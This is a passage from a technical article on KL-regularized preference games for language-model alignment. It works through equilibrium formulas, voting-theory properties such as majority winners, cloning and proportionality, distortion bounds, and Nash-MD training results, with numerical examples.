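At equilibrium, the win rate of each answer minus τ log(π*(y)/μ(y)) equals the same constant c. Averaging over the policy's own answers identifies c. The win rates average to 1/2, since a policy ties with itself, and the log ratios average to the KL divergence. So c = 1/2 − τ KL(π*, μ), and

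P(y ≻ π*) − 1/2 = τ[log(π*(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π*, μ)].

Raters prefer an answer to the policy's output exactly when training has raised that answer's log-probability by more than the average over the policy's answers. In the cycle at τ = 0.1, training multiplied C's probability by 4.26, which raised its log-probability by 1.45. The average increase, which is the divergence, was 0.42. Multiplying the difference by τ gives C's margin of 0.103.

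Since π*(y) cannot exceed one and the divergence cannot be negative, the margin is at most τ log(1/μ(y)). At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for training, raters prefer an answer with a reference probability of 1% to the policy's output in at most 53.7% of comparisons. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, the bound is 61%. For one wording of a long text, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative, but it can still be useful for a group of equally good texts as a whole.

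In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, Vojnović (2026) defines a maximal lottery as a distribution over answers that wins at least half the time against every other distribution, and an ε-maximal lottery as one that wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time. By the result above, the regularized equilibrium is an ε-maximal lottery, with ε equal to τ times the log of one over the smallest reference probability. Vojnović also studies several models that observe one another while each keeps its own fixed reference. Their policies generally differ at a fixed point, but any weighted average of them is an approximate maximal lottery for the raters' preferences combined with matching weights.

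A majority winner is an answer that more than half of raters prefer to each alternative. The margin identity limits how far training can fall short of one. Suppose w beats every other answer by a margin of at least m, so that its margin over the policy is at least m(1 − π*(w)). Treating all the other answers as one cannot increase the KL divergence. Putting both facts into the identity and cancelling 1 − π*(w) gives

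log(π*(w)/(1 − π*(w))) ≥ log(μ(w)/(1 − μ(w))) + m/τ.

The right-hand side is the two-answer formula with w's narrowest majority, m, so w gets at least as much probability against many alternatives as it would against a single one that it beats by m. Cycles among the other answers cannot reduce its probability below this bound. It gets more than half the probability whenever τ is below m/log((1 − μ(w))/μ(w)). At τ = 0.008, an answer that starts at 1% and wins every comparison by at least 55 to 45 ends with at least 84%.

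At higher temperatures the guarantee can be weak. In the earlier three-answer example, B was the majority winner and τ was 0.25. The bound guarantees B a share of only 28%, and its actual share was 34%.

### Removing the penalty

Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*, determine how fast logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games as τ falls. They measure error as the sum of what each player could gain, before any penalty, by switching to a best reply. If the players have M and N actions, the largest possible error is τ(log M + log N), up to constant factors.

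The margin identity explains the upper bound in this result for preference games. With a uniform reference over n answers, neither player can gain more than τ log n. A simple game shows that the logarithm cannot be removed. In this game, one answer beats all the others by the same margin, and the others tie among themselves. If the margin is τ log(n − 1), the winner gets exactly half the probability, and a player who switched to always giving it would gain half that margin. With 1,001 answers and τ = 0.05, an answer can win every comparison by 84.5% to 15.5% and still make up only half of the model's output.

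The number of possible texts is so large that a bound based on log n is of little use for a language model with a uniform reference. For smooth payoffs over continuous actions, with a well-behaved equilibrium on finitely many points, Nguyen and colleagues obtain an error of about τ/2 times the total number of dimensions. This suggests that a huge number of options adds less error when many of them are close substitutes, although texts are not points in a smooth space.

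When a game has several Nash equilibria, the penalty selects one of them as τ goes to zero. Any Nash policy ν at least ties on average, so π* wins against it at most half the time. But π* also wins at least 1/2 + τ KL(π*, μ) − τ KL(ν, μ) of the time, by the guarantee derived earlier, so KL(π*, μ) is no larger than KL(ν, μ). The limit is therefore the Nash equilibrium closest to the reference in KL divergence. It is unique because Nash policies form a convex set and the divergence is strictly convex. With a uniform reference, it is the most evenly spread Nash equilibrium.

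For example, suppose raters split evenly between A and B and prefer either to C. Any mixture of A and B is then a Nash equilibrium. If the reference model gives A 2%, B 8% and C 90%, the regularized equilibrium approaches 20% A and 80% B as τ goes to 0. C disappears, but B remains four times as likely as A, as it was in the reference model.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that the maximal lottery is unique whenever an odd number of voters submit complete rankings, so exact ties of this kind may be rare. Near-ties have much the same effect unless τ is small compared with the margin.

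### Majority winners and the reference

Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984) proposed maximal lotteries as a voting rule. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show that Nash learning from human feedback approximates this rule, and they use the rule to criticize RLHF. In their example, two of five people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the majority winner, but red wins the Borda count, which gives a colour one point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF based on the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, so it also puts red first.

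The maximal lottery picks blue with certainty, but the regularized equilibrium can make red more likely than blue, even with a uniform reference. In this game, the log ratio of red's probability to blue's is (0.5π(green) − 0.1)/τ, so red is more likely than blue whenever green's probability exceeds 20%, which happens when τ is above about 0.433. At τ = 1 the model answers red 37% of the time, blue 36% and green 27%. At τ = 0.1 it answers blue 64% of the time.

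A strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference, so each answer's win rate against the policy is close to its win rate against the reference. If the reference is uniform, ranking answers by these win rates gives the Borda order. As the penalty strength τ falls, the preference game moves from the Borda ranking towards the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that RLHF with a penalty aligns a model to a midpoint between the highest-scoring answer and a pretrained model with no alignment guarantees. The same warning applies to the preference game.

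When there is no majority winner, voting theorists look at the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. If there are no ties, a maximal lottery gives no probability to answers outside the Smith set. A model trained with a penalty can still give those answers. For example, the 90–10 cycle could have a fourth answer, D, that loses to each of the others by 90 to 10. If the reference gives D 90% and divides the remaining 10% among A, B and C in the earlier proportions, the trained model still gives D 19% of the time at τ = 0.1. That share shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−0.4/τ) as τ falls further.

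In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine how much the exact payoffs matter in the game without a penalty, letting the payoff be any function Ψ of the share t who prefer one answer to another. The game always selects a majority winner if and only if Ψ(t) is less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2 and at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2. For continuous Ψ, the solution always stays within the Smith set if and only if Ψ also treats wins and losses symmetrically, meaning that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t. The log-odds payoff, log(t/(1 − t)), and the raw preference share both satisfy these two conditions.

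Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because a learned preference model can be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the right answer. A penalty removes much of that protection. Suppose a preference model estimates an 80% majority as 51%. Without a penalty, the winner still gets all the probability. In a two-answer game with τ = 0.008, a winner that starts at 1% probability would end at about 3% under the 51% estimate, but near certainty under the correct 80%.

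### How often there is no majority winner

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the unpenalized game gives a mixture exactly when there is no majority winner. When there are no ties, the mixture contains at least three answers. They then estimate how likely a majority winner is if raters' rankings are random, with some rankings more likely than others within fixed limits. With n answers, the probability shrinks roughly like 1/√n for three raters and almost like 1/n for many raters, so cycles become nearly certain as n grows.

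*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites strong empirical evidence that most political elections have a majority winner, and calls the assumption that all rankings are equally likely highly unrealistic. In simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depended on their positions in a space of opinions, a majority winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and 59% with 50. Across several models with up to 30 options, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average.

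Neither kind of evidence settles the question for language models. A prompt has far more possible answers than an election has candidates, but raters' opinions of them are far from random, and many answers are minor variations on one another. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that on two benchmarks, one model beat all the others in the combined results, but some individual prompts had no such winner. Preference training is more like the individual-prompt case, since the policy can differ from one prompt to the next.

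With a penalty, the policy stays mixed even when there is a majority winner, so a mixture is no longer evidence that raters disagree. If a model alternates between three answers, a developer cannot tell from that alone whether raters' preferences form a cycle or the penalty kept the model close to the reference policy.

### Duplicated answers

A voting rule should not give an option more weight because someone submitted several versions of it. Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to one another, and a cloning-consistent rule gives the other options the same probabilities however many clones there are. Composition-consistency adds that the rule must divide the clones' total probability among them as it would in a separate vote on the clones alone. Brandl and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with both composition-consistency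 and population-consistency. Population-consistency means that if the rule chooses the same lottery for two separate groups of voters, it also chooses that lottery for the combined group. Brandl and Brandt extend the theorem to finite numbers of voters, though it still requires an unlimited supply of possible options.

Whether a regularized equilibrium passes the cloning test depends on the reference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, τ is 0.1, and the reference gives each answer probability one half. A then gets 73%. Suppose B is then replaced by ten wordings of it that raters like equally well. If the wordings share B's half of the reference, the two-answer formula applies to them as a group and A keeps its 73%. If the reference is uniform over all eleven answers, A's share falls to 21%, and even three wordings would bring it below half under a uniform reference.

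An entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform reference, therefore favours ideas that can be worded in many ways. Using a pretrained model as the reference avoids this to the extent that the model divides a single probability among the wordings of an idea. But if a claim appears ten times as often in the training text, the reference will probably give it more probability, which raises its probability in the equilibrium too.

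Splitting an answer into versions that share its reference probability can also change their total probability under the policy when raters prefer one version to another. Suppose A and B tie, each with half the reference probability, and B is split into two equally common versions. Raters prefer the first version to the second by 90 to 10, and both still tie with A. At τ = 0.1, A's probability rises from 50% to 57%. Moving towards the better version of B incurs a penalty but yields no advantage in comparisons within B, because the opponent makes the same move, so the B group as a whole loses probability. As τ goes to zero, A's share rises to two thirds, because the limit is the Nash equilibrium closest to the reference, and the reference gives A twice the probability of the better version of B.

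### Which axioms survive a penalty

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* concludes that penalizing departures from a reference improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, also called the maximal lottery. It also concludes that the Borda rule fails key axioms even with a penalty. Ma and colleagues list four properties that Ezgi Korkmaz established for the KL-regularized equilibrium in *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences* (2026): independence of irrelevant alternatives, population-consistency, a regularized form of Pareto optimality, and approximate strategy-proofness.

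Regularized equilibrium satisfies population-consistency: if the same policy solves the game for each of two groups of raters, with the same τ and reference, it also solves the game for the merged group. The policy's win rates for the merged group are weighted averages of its win rates for the two groups, and the equilibrium condition is linear in the win rates, so it still holds.

Whether the equilibrium satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives depends on the definition. In one version, the choice from a set of answers may depend only on how raters compare the answers in that set. The equilibrium satisfies this version if the reference for the set is fixed, because no other comparison enters the formula. In a stricter version, adding an answer must never reverse the order of two others. The equilibrium violates this version in the colour example. With only red and blue available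 and a uniform reference, blue is more probable than red at every temperature τ. Adding green makes red more probable than blue when τ exceeds 0.433.

Ordinary Pareto optimality requires giving zero probability to an answer that every rater ranks below some other available answer. With a KL penalty, the worse answer always keeps some probability if the reference can give it. Training always raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, because the better answer has the higher win rate. The worse answer can still be more common than the better one if it was common enough in the reference.

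The gain in strategy-proofness is easier to measure. Without a penalty, one dishonest rater can reverse a 501 to 500 majority and move the policy from one answer to the other. Ma and colleagues use a stability bound under which the equilibrium of a regularized game changes by at most the change in payoffs divided by the regularizer's strength, τ. For a KL penalty and N raters with equal weight, a single rater can change the probability of any set of answers by at most 1/(2Nτ). With 1,000 raters, that limit is half a percentage point at τ = 0.1 and about six points at τ = 0.008. A larger τ makes manipulation less effective but weakens the guarantee for majority winners.

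### Matching the raters' shares

A developer who wants the model's replies to divide as raters do needs a target distribution when there are more than two answers. A common target makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its Bradley–Terry score. Shi and colleagues call this goal preference matching. They prove that no smooth, learnable function Ψ of pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium equal to such a target, even when raters fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

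Part of the conflict is visible without the full proof. When raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and no scores tie, the answer with the highest score is a majority winner. Any game that always selects majority winners therefore gives that answer a probability of one, whether its narrowest majority is 51% or 99%. The theorem also covers payoffs that do not always select majority winners.

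The theorem covers only games without a penalty, so adding one offers a way around it. If the payoff is the log-odds of the preference share and raters fit the Bradley–Terry model, an answer's payoff against any opponent is its own score minus a term that depends only on the opponent. The game then has the same solution as RLHF. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, that solution matches the target, as it did with two answers. If raters' preferences form a cycle, there are no Bradley–Terry scores to match, so a developer would first have to decide some other way what a fair division of answers would be.

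## Users who disagree and choose inconsistently

A 60% majority may include people who care a great deal about the choice and others who would barely notice it, but the preference game counts all their comparisons equally. Average utility instead scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it is worth to each user, and the best answer is the one with the highest average score. An answer can win most comparisons and still have a lower average than another. The size of the gap depends partly on how reliably people pick the answer that is worth more to them.

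### Rater consistency and temperature

The Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^−d), can also describe one rater's choices. The difference d is then b(u(y) − u(y′)), where u(y) is what answer y is worth to that rater and b is the rater's consistency. A rater with b = 0 chooses at random. If the best possible answer is worth 1 more than the worst, a rater offered both picks the worst 27% of the time with b = 1 and 0.7% of the time with b = 5. This is the logit rule again, but b is not the λ that economists estimate from people playing games, because a rater has no opponent to anticipate.

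Suppose all users agree that answer 1 is worth 0.2 more than answer 2. With b = 5, answer 1 wins 73.1% of comparisons, and at τ = 0.05 the two-answer formula multiplies its odds by e^(0.231/0.05), or about 100. With the same 0.2 difference but b = 1, answer 1 wins 55.0% of comparisons, and the formula multiplies its odds by only 2.7.

For small gaps in utility, the majority exceeds one half by about b/4 times the gap, so the shift in log-odds is roughly

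b × gap/(4τ).

Doubling b then has the same effect as halving τ. With raters whose consistency is 1, a developer could still get the 100-fold shift by lowering τ to 0.011. In reward-based training the equivalence is exact, because the fitted difference in scores is b × gap and the shift is b × gap/τ.

If a trained model stays close to its reference, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the developer set a strong penalty or the raters were careless. The developer knows τ but usually not b, and can't infer b from the win rate. A 73.1% majority could come from raters with b = 5 and a gap of 0.2, or from raters with b = 1 and a gap of 1. It could also come from raters who never err, 73.1% of whom prefer answer 1. The equilibrium is the same in all three cases, but the utility at stake differs.

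### A lukewarm majority

When users disagree, b can have an effect that τ cannot. Suppose people ask whether a cold remedy is safe. Answer A is a short yes, and answer B is a long list of drug interactions. For 75% of users, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. The other 25% take a medicine that reacts with the remedy, so B is worth 1 to them and A is worth 0. The average utility is 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B.

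With a reference that gives each answer half the time, the average utility before training is 0.20. Training at τ = 0.05 leads to these equilibria:

| Rater consistency b | Comparisons won by A | Probability of A after training | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 40% | 0.210 |
| 3 | 49.6% | 48% | 0.202 |
| 5 | 55.0% | 73% | 0.177 |
| 10 | 66.1% | 96% | 0.154 |
| No errors | 75.0% | 99% | 0.151 |

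More consistent raters make the outcome worse. Raters err less when more is at stake, so how often they err indicates how much they care. If nobody errs, the comparisons show which answer each rater prefers but not how strongly. At b = 1, the minority picks B 73% of the time and the majority picks A only 55% of the time, so B wins despite having fewer supporters. At b = 5, the minority picks B 99% of the time and can go little higher, while the majority picks A 73% of the time. A becomes the majority winner once b passes about 3.2.

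Changing τ only affects how far the policy moves. At b = 5, lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises A's probability from 73% to 99%, which takes the policy further in the wrong direction.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, assuming unlimited data. If the method has to stay within a KL limit, so does the policy it is compared with. In the cold-remedy example with b = 5 and no KL limit, the Nash policy always answers A, and the ratio is 0.25/0.15, or 1.67.

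For the Nash method, they prove that the distortion is at most

(b/2) × (1 + e^−b)/(1 − e^−b).

For large b, the bound is close to b/2, or more precisely (½ + o(1))·b. It equals 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.53 at b = 5. If users choose the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, b is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The bound holds for every reference policy and every KL limit, however the developer selects the pairs that raters compare.

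The proof rests on the flattening of the logistic curve. At b = 5, a user with a very small gap in utility moves the expected win rate by 1.25 times that gap, while a user with a gap of 1 moves it by 0.493. Per unit of utility, the smallest gaps therefore count 2.53 times as much as the largest, and comparisons can't misweigh people's interests by more than that. Write U for average utility and s for the probability that a rater picks the best possible answer over the worst. For any two answers,

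P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (b/4)·U(x) − (s − 1/2)·U(y).

The inequality also holds on average when x and y come from two policies. Here x comes from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility inside the KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy inside the limit, so the left-hand side is not negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most (b/4)/(s − 1/2) times the Nash policy's, which is the bound.

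If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a better ratio. Gölz and colleagues show this with a population whose comparisons are all coin flips. With b = 5, suppose about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The two groups cancel out in every comparison, so the data can't identify the special answer, although its average utility is 2.53 times that of any other. With many answers to choose from, a method will rarely pick it. Several comparisons per user could in principle reveal it through patterns in each person's choices. But the bound still applies to any rule that rarely picks an answer that loses to all the others, including the Nash method and RLHF.

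### Why reward-based training can do much worse

Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about b when b is large, and at most the square of the Nash bound, which is 6.4 at b = 5. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in b. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

The exponential case needs three answers. Take b = 10, and let 1 user in 2,200 value Y at 1 and the other answers at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. X's average utility is 220 times Y's, and X wins 73% of direct comparisons with Y. But suppose nearly all the training comparisons include Z. X beats Z in 0.035% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 0.050%, because the few users who want Y choose it almost every time, while the majority, who mildly prefer X to Y, almost always choose Z over either. The reward model therefore scores Y above X. This does no harm if the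 policy can move to Z. But if the reference policy almost never gives Z, the KL limit leaves a choice between X and Y, and RLHF chooses Y. The Nash method uses the direct comparison and chooses X.

The example needs unusual data. By the same arithmetic, Y outscores X only if X and Y each make up less than about one in 3,000 of the answers raters see, even though the reference model gives each nearly half the time. Developers often sample answers for comparison from the reference model itself, and for that case Gölz and colleagues know of no lower bound on distortion worse than the one without a KL limit. They also prove that the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound if the developer may choose which answers to pair.

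*The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a fix within reward-based training and reports that its estimates converge to the direction of the population's average utility. The coin-flip population shows that no method can guarantee this in general from one comparison per user, so such a method has to assume something about how utilities vary.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee for a KL limit carries over to a KL penalty by the same proof, because the regularized equilibrium wins at least half the time against any policy no further from the reference than itself. But the limit on which policies it is compared with then depends on its own distance from the reference. Gölz and colleagues refuse to define distortion this way, because a method that always returned the reference would score a perfect 1. Their guarantee for the penalized game has the same weakness, because at a high τ the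 policy stays close to the reference and is compared only with others that do too.

In the cold-remedy example at b = 5 and τ = 0.05, the equilibrium's average utility is 0.177. The best policy equally close to the reference reaches 0.223, so the ratio is 1.26, well below the bound of 2.53. But the untrained reference had an average utility of 0.20, so a method can meet the guarantee and still leave users worse off on average than no training.

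Putting the equilibrium's guaranteed win rate into the inequality for average utility also gives a bound for rivals outside the limit. With D for the distortion bound, any rival policy π satisfies

U(π*) ≥ U(π)/D − (4τ/b)·(KL(π, μ) − KL(π*, μ)).

A policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 1% has a divergence of 4.6 from the reference. At τ = 0.008 and b = 5, the equilibrium's average utility is at least 39% of that answer's average utility, minus 0.03. At τ = 1, the subtracted term can reach 3.7, so the inequality gives no guarantee.

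A ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility, so neither it nor the worst-case bound means much until someone decides what a worthless answer is. In the example, halving every utility, adding 0.5 to each, and doubling b leaves every rater's choices unchanged, but lowers the ratio without a penalty from 1.67 to 1.09 and raises the worst-case bound from 2.53 to 5.0.

A method can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one error-free comparison per person. They then computed distortion separately for six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, with a KL limit of 0.5 around an even reference. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 under the Nash method and 1.12 under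 the untrained reference. Nash training raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. The theoretical bound is infinite when raters make no errors, so the 1.28 figure also suggests that distortion in real populations can be far below the worst case.

The proposed remedy keeps the game but lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, so that no fixed policy within the KL limit has much of an advantage over it in any group. This reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. In the cold-remedy example, a model with data on who took the other medicine could give everyone the answer they need, for an average utility of 0.40 instead of 0.25 with the best single answer. The method requires data on users' group membership in both training and use, and a developer has to name the groups in advance.

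### Dividing answers in proportion

Without a penalty, both RLHF and the Nash method give all the probability to the answer a majority prefers, even when that majority is narrow. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They want each answer's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of raters who rank it first.

Pairwise data limit those shares but don't fully reveal them. If 55% of raters prefer C to A, at most 45% can rank A first. Kim and colleagues take each answer's lowest win rate against any alternative as the upper limit on its share, and make the answer's probability proportional to that limit. In the earlier population, 45% of raters rank the answers A-B-C, 30% B-C-A and 25% C-A-B. The lowest win rates of A, B and C are also 45%, 30% and 25%, so the rule matches the first choices exactly, which the Nash equilibrium did not.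 The match is not always exact, and Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its share.

They also prove that no rule can both guarantee proportionality and always choose a majority winner. A rule that gives the winner all the probability leaves none for other people's first choices. Their adjustable version can favor either goal. They tested it on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. As its win rate against a random choice of film rose from 60% to 78%, the guaranteed fraction of each film's share fell from 0.49 to 0. The Nash method won 77% of these comparisons and gave no probability to some films that people had ranked first. The proportional rule was harder to manipulate in most settings.

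The experiments with the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used DPO as the comparison, so they don't test the Nash method. On questions about favourite colours, the fully proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the original model, against 86% for DPO. On prompts where groups of raters wanted different styles, it won 84%, against 85% for DPO, and raised the guaranteed fraction from 0.38 to 0.50.

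A penalty keeps the answer a narrow majority prefers from getting all the probability, but that answer can still get far more than its share of the raters. With an even reference and τ = 0.008, a 51% majority for A gives A a probability of 78%, and an uneven reference can move that probability further from 51%. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to avoid relying on narrow margins, which may be noise. Its opponent chooses both a rival policy and the least favourable preference matrix within a set distance of the estimate. In summarization tests, outside language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained with Nash-MD in five of six configurations.

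A stronger reply is that raters can choose inconsistently. Kim and colleagues assume that each rater has a strict ranking and reports it without error. If all users agree that answer 1 is worth 0.2 more than answer 2 but have a consistency of 1, they will pick answer 2 by mistake in 45% of comparisons. The proportional rule would then give answer 2 in 45% of responses even though every user prefers answer 1, while the Nash method without a penalty would never give it.

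Proportionality doesn't reliably raise average utility either. It does in the cold-remedy example at b = 5, where it gives A 55% of the time and the average is 0.195, compared with 0.15 for the unpenalized Nash policy. But suppose 90% of users value only A, 10% value only B, and all of them care equally. Always answering A then gives an average of 0.90, while dividing the answers 90 to 10 gives 0.82. The rule also can't have a better worst-case distortion than the Nash method when each user supplies one comparison, since no method can. The argument for proportionality therefore has to be that a minority is entitled to some share of the answers even if that lowers the average.

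### Counting the worst outcomes more heavily

Horwitz and colleagues replace each answer's average win rate with a risk-sensitive measure, such as the average of its worst quarter of outcomes, and otherwise leave the equilibrium condition unchanged. Suppose answer X wins 90% of comparisons with half of the opponent's answers and 10% with the other half, while answer Y wins 50% against all of them. Both have an average win rate of 50%, so the ordinary game treats them alike. The average of the worst quarter of outcomes is 10% for X and 50% for Y.

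They trained models on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. An answer won if a language-model judge preferred it and a second model rated it safer. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, their best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of the time, against 27.1% for a comparable model trained on average win rates. The reported spreads were about ten points, and the evaluation used only 100 samples. On the worst quarter of prompts, the five risk-sensitive versions gained between 0.2 and 5.0 points when averaged over four types of prompt. Individual results ranged from 4.7 points worse to 6.6 points better.

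These results don't show that the method protects a minority of users, because they concern difficult prompts and the main experiments applied the risk measure to the opponent's answers. The framework does allow a risk measure over raters. In the cold-remedy example at b = 5, B is the safer answer by that measure, because the worst quarter of raters for B, who belong to the majority, choose it over A 27% of the time, while the worst quarter for A, the minority, choose A over B only 0.7% of the time.

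However, replacing either answer with the other makes some group worse off, which favors whichever answer is already common. With an even reference and τ = 0.05, there is more than one equilibrium. One gives A 99% of the time, and another almost never gives it. Raising τ above about 0.18 leaves only one. Horwitz and colleagues' convergence proof likewise requires a KL weight that is large relative to the effect of the risk measure. The ordinary game has a single equilibrium at every positive τ, but a developer who wants to protect the minority in this way may need a larger τ to get one, which keeps the policy closer to its reference.

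## Training experiments with fixed and moving references

The equilibria in the earlier examples came from solving an equation. A developer can't do that for a language model, because the equation has a component for every possible text and the win rates have to be estimated from samples. Training instead adjusts the policy in small steps. The methods differ in which opponent the policy faces, and some also replace the reference during training, which changes the solution they move toward.

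### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a family of methods that update a distribution by multiplying its probabilities. Each step first mixes the current policy π_t with the reference by averaging their log-probabilities. With η for the step size, the mixture is

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

The mixture is both the opponent and the starting point of the update:

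π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)).

Each step therefore pulls the policy slightly towards the reference, then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate. Online mirror descent, an older method, makes the same update but measures the win rates against π_t itself.

With two answers, the choice of opponent makes no difference, as before. Each step multiplies the distance between the policy's log-odds and the equilibrium log-odds by 1 − ητ. At τ = 0.008 and a step size of η = 1, halving the distance takes about 86 steps. With a step size of 1/τ, the policy reaches the equilibrium in one step.

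For larger games, Munos and colleagues prove that every step satisfies

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

The first term is the progress a step makes, and the second allows for overshooting. They let the step size fall as η = 2/(τ(t + 2)). If the divergence before a step is at most 8/(τ²(t + 1)), substituting this η shows that it is at most 8/(τ²(t + 2)) afterwards, so after T steps

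KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The bound applies to the last policy. Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all the policies converges, and a developer would have to store every policy to use that average. The bound also doesn't get worse when the reference gives some answers very low probability.

The guarantee weakens quickly as τ falls. At τ = 0.1, 10,000 steps guarantee a divergence below 0.08. At τ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, 30,000 steps guarantee only a divergence below 4.2, and guaranteeing one below 0.1 takes 1.25 million steps. These figures assume exact win rates for every answer at each step.

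The version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG, uses ordinary policy-gradient training and keeps the reference's share of the opponent fixed. That changes where training ends up. The policy stops moving when

log π(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ m)/τ + constant,

where m is the mixture of π and μ. This makes π the best reply to a blend of itself and the reference, whereas the equilibrium is the best reply to itself. In the earlier cycle, where each answer beats the next by 90 to 10 and the reference gives A 80%, the resting points at τ = 0.1 are:

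| Reference's share of the opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 1 (best response to the reference) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Only self-play targets the regularized equilibrium. The theoretical algorithm also mixes the reference into its opponent, but this doesn't cause a problem because the reference's share, ητ, shrinks to zero. Simulations in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* are consistent with this. With a constant step size, Nash-MD settled at a visible distance from the equilibrium, and Nash-MD-PG converged only when the KL weight was large.

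### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues trained Nash-MD-PG on a summarization task with eight different opponents, from pure self-play to the fixed reference. They also trained a reward-based (RLHF) baseline. A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the summaries. These are the trained policies' win rates:

| Reference's share of the opponent | Against the reference | Against self-play | Against the RLHF baseline |
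|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only to beat the reference beat it least often. One likely reason is that a policy soon wins nearly every comparison against a weak opponent, and then learns little more because the results hardly distinguish a good summary from a very good one.

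Munos and colleagues conclude that a small share of the reference works better than either extreme. Their evidence is strong against a large share but weaker for the claim that a small share beats self-play. The win rate against self-play drops by nearly nine points between shares of 0.125 and 0.25, then recovers by four. A smooth effect of mixing wouldn't produce that pattern, so some of the lead at 0.125 is probably variation between training runs. In their other variant, the opponent was a moving average of the policy's past parameters. This variant won 46.8% and 32.0% of comparisons with the RLHF baseline at its two settings.

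Munos and colleagues warn against using the last column to compare game-based methods with reward-based ones in general. The game-based policies learned from a preference model and the baseline from a reward model, so a difference in results could come from the quality of either model. They also used the same settings for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one. Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method, which Munos and colleagues suggest may explain why the two papers' results differ.

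### The direction of the divergence

The penalty so far has been KL(π, μ), which averages over the policy's answers and is called the reverse KL divergence in machine learning. The forward KL divergence, KL(μ, π), averages over the reference's answers. Using it as the penalty instead gives a different equilibrium.

To find it, move a sliver of probability between two answers as before. The forward penalty contributes τμ(y)/π(y) to the gain from adding probability to y, so at the maximum

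q(y) + τ μ(y)/π(y) = c

for every answer the reference can give. Multiplying by π(y) and adding up over the answers gives c = 1/2 + τ, because a policy wins half its comparisons with itself. The equilibrium is therefore

π*(y) = τ μ(y) / (τ + 1/2 − P(y ≻ π*)).

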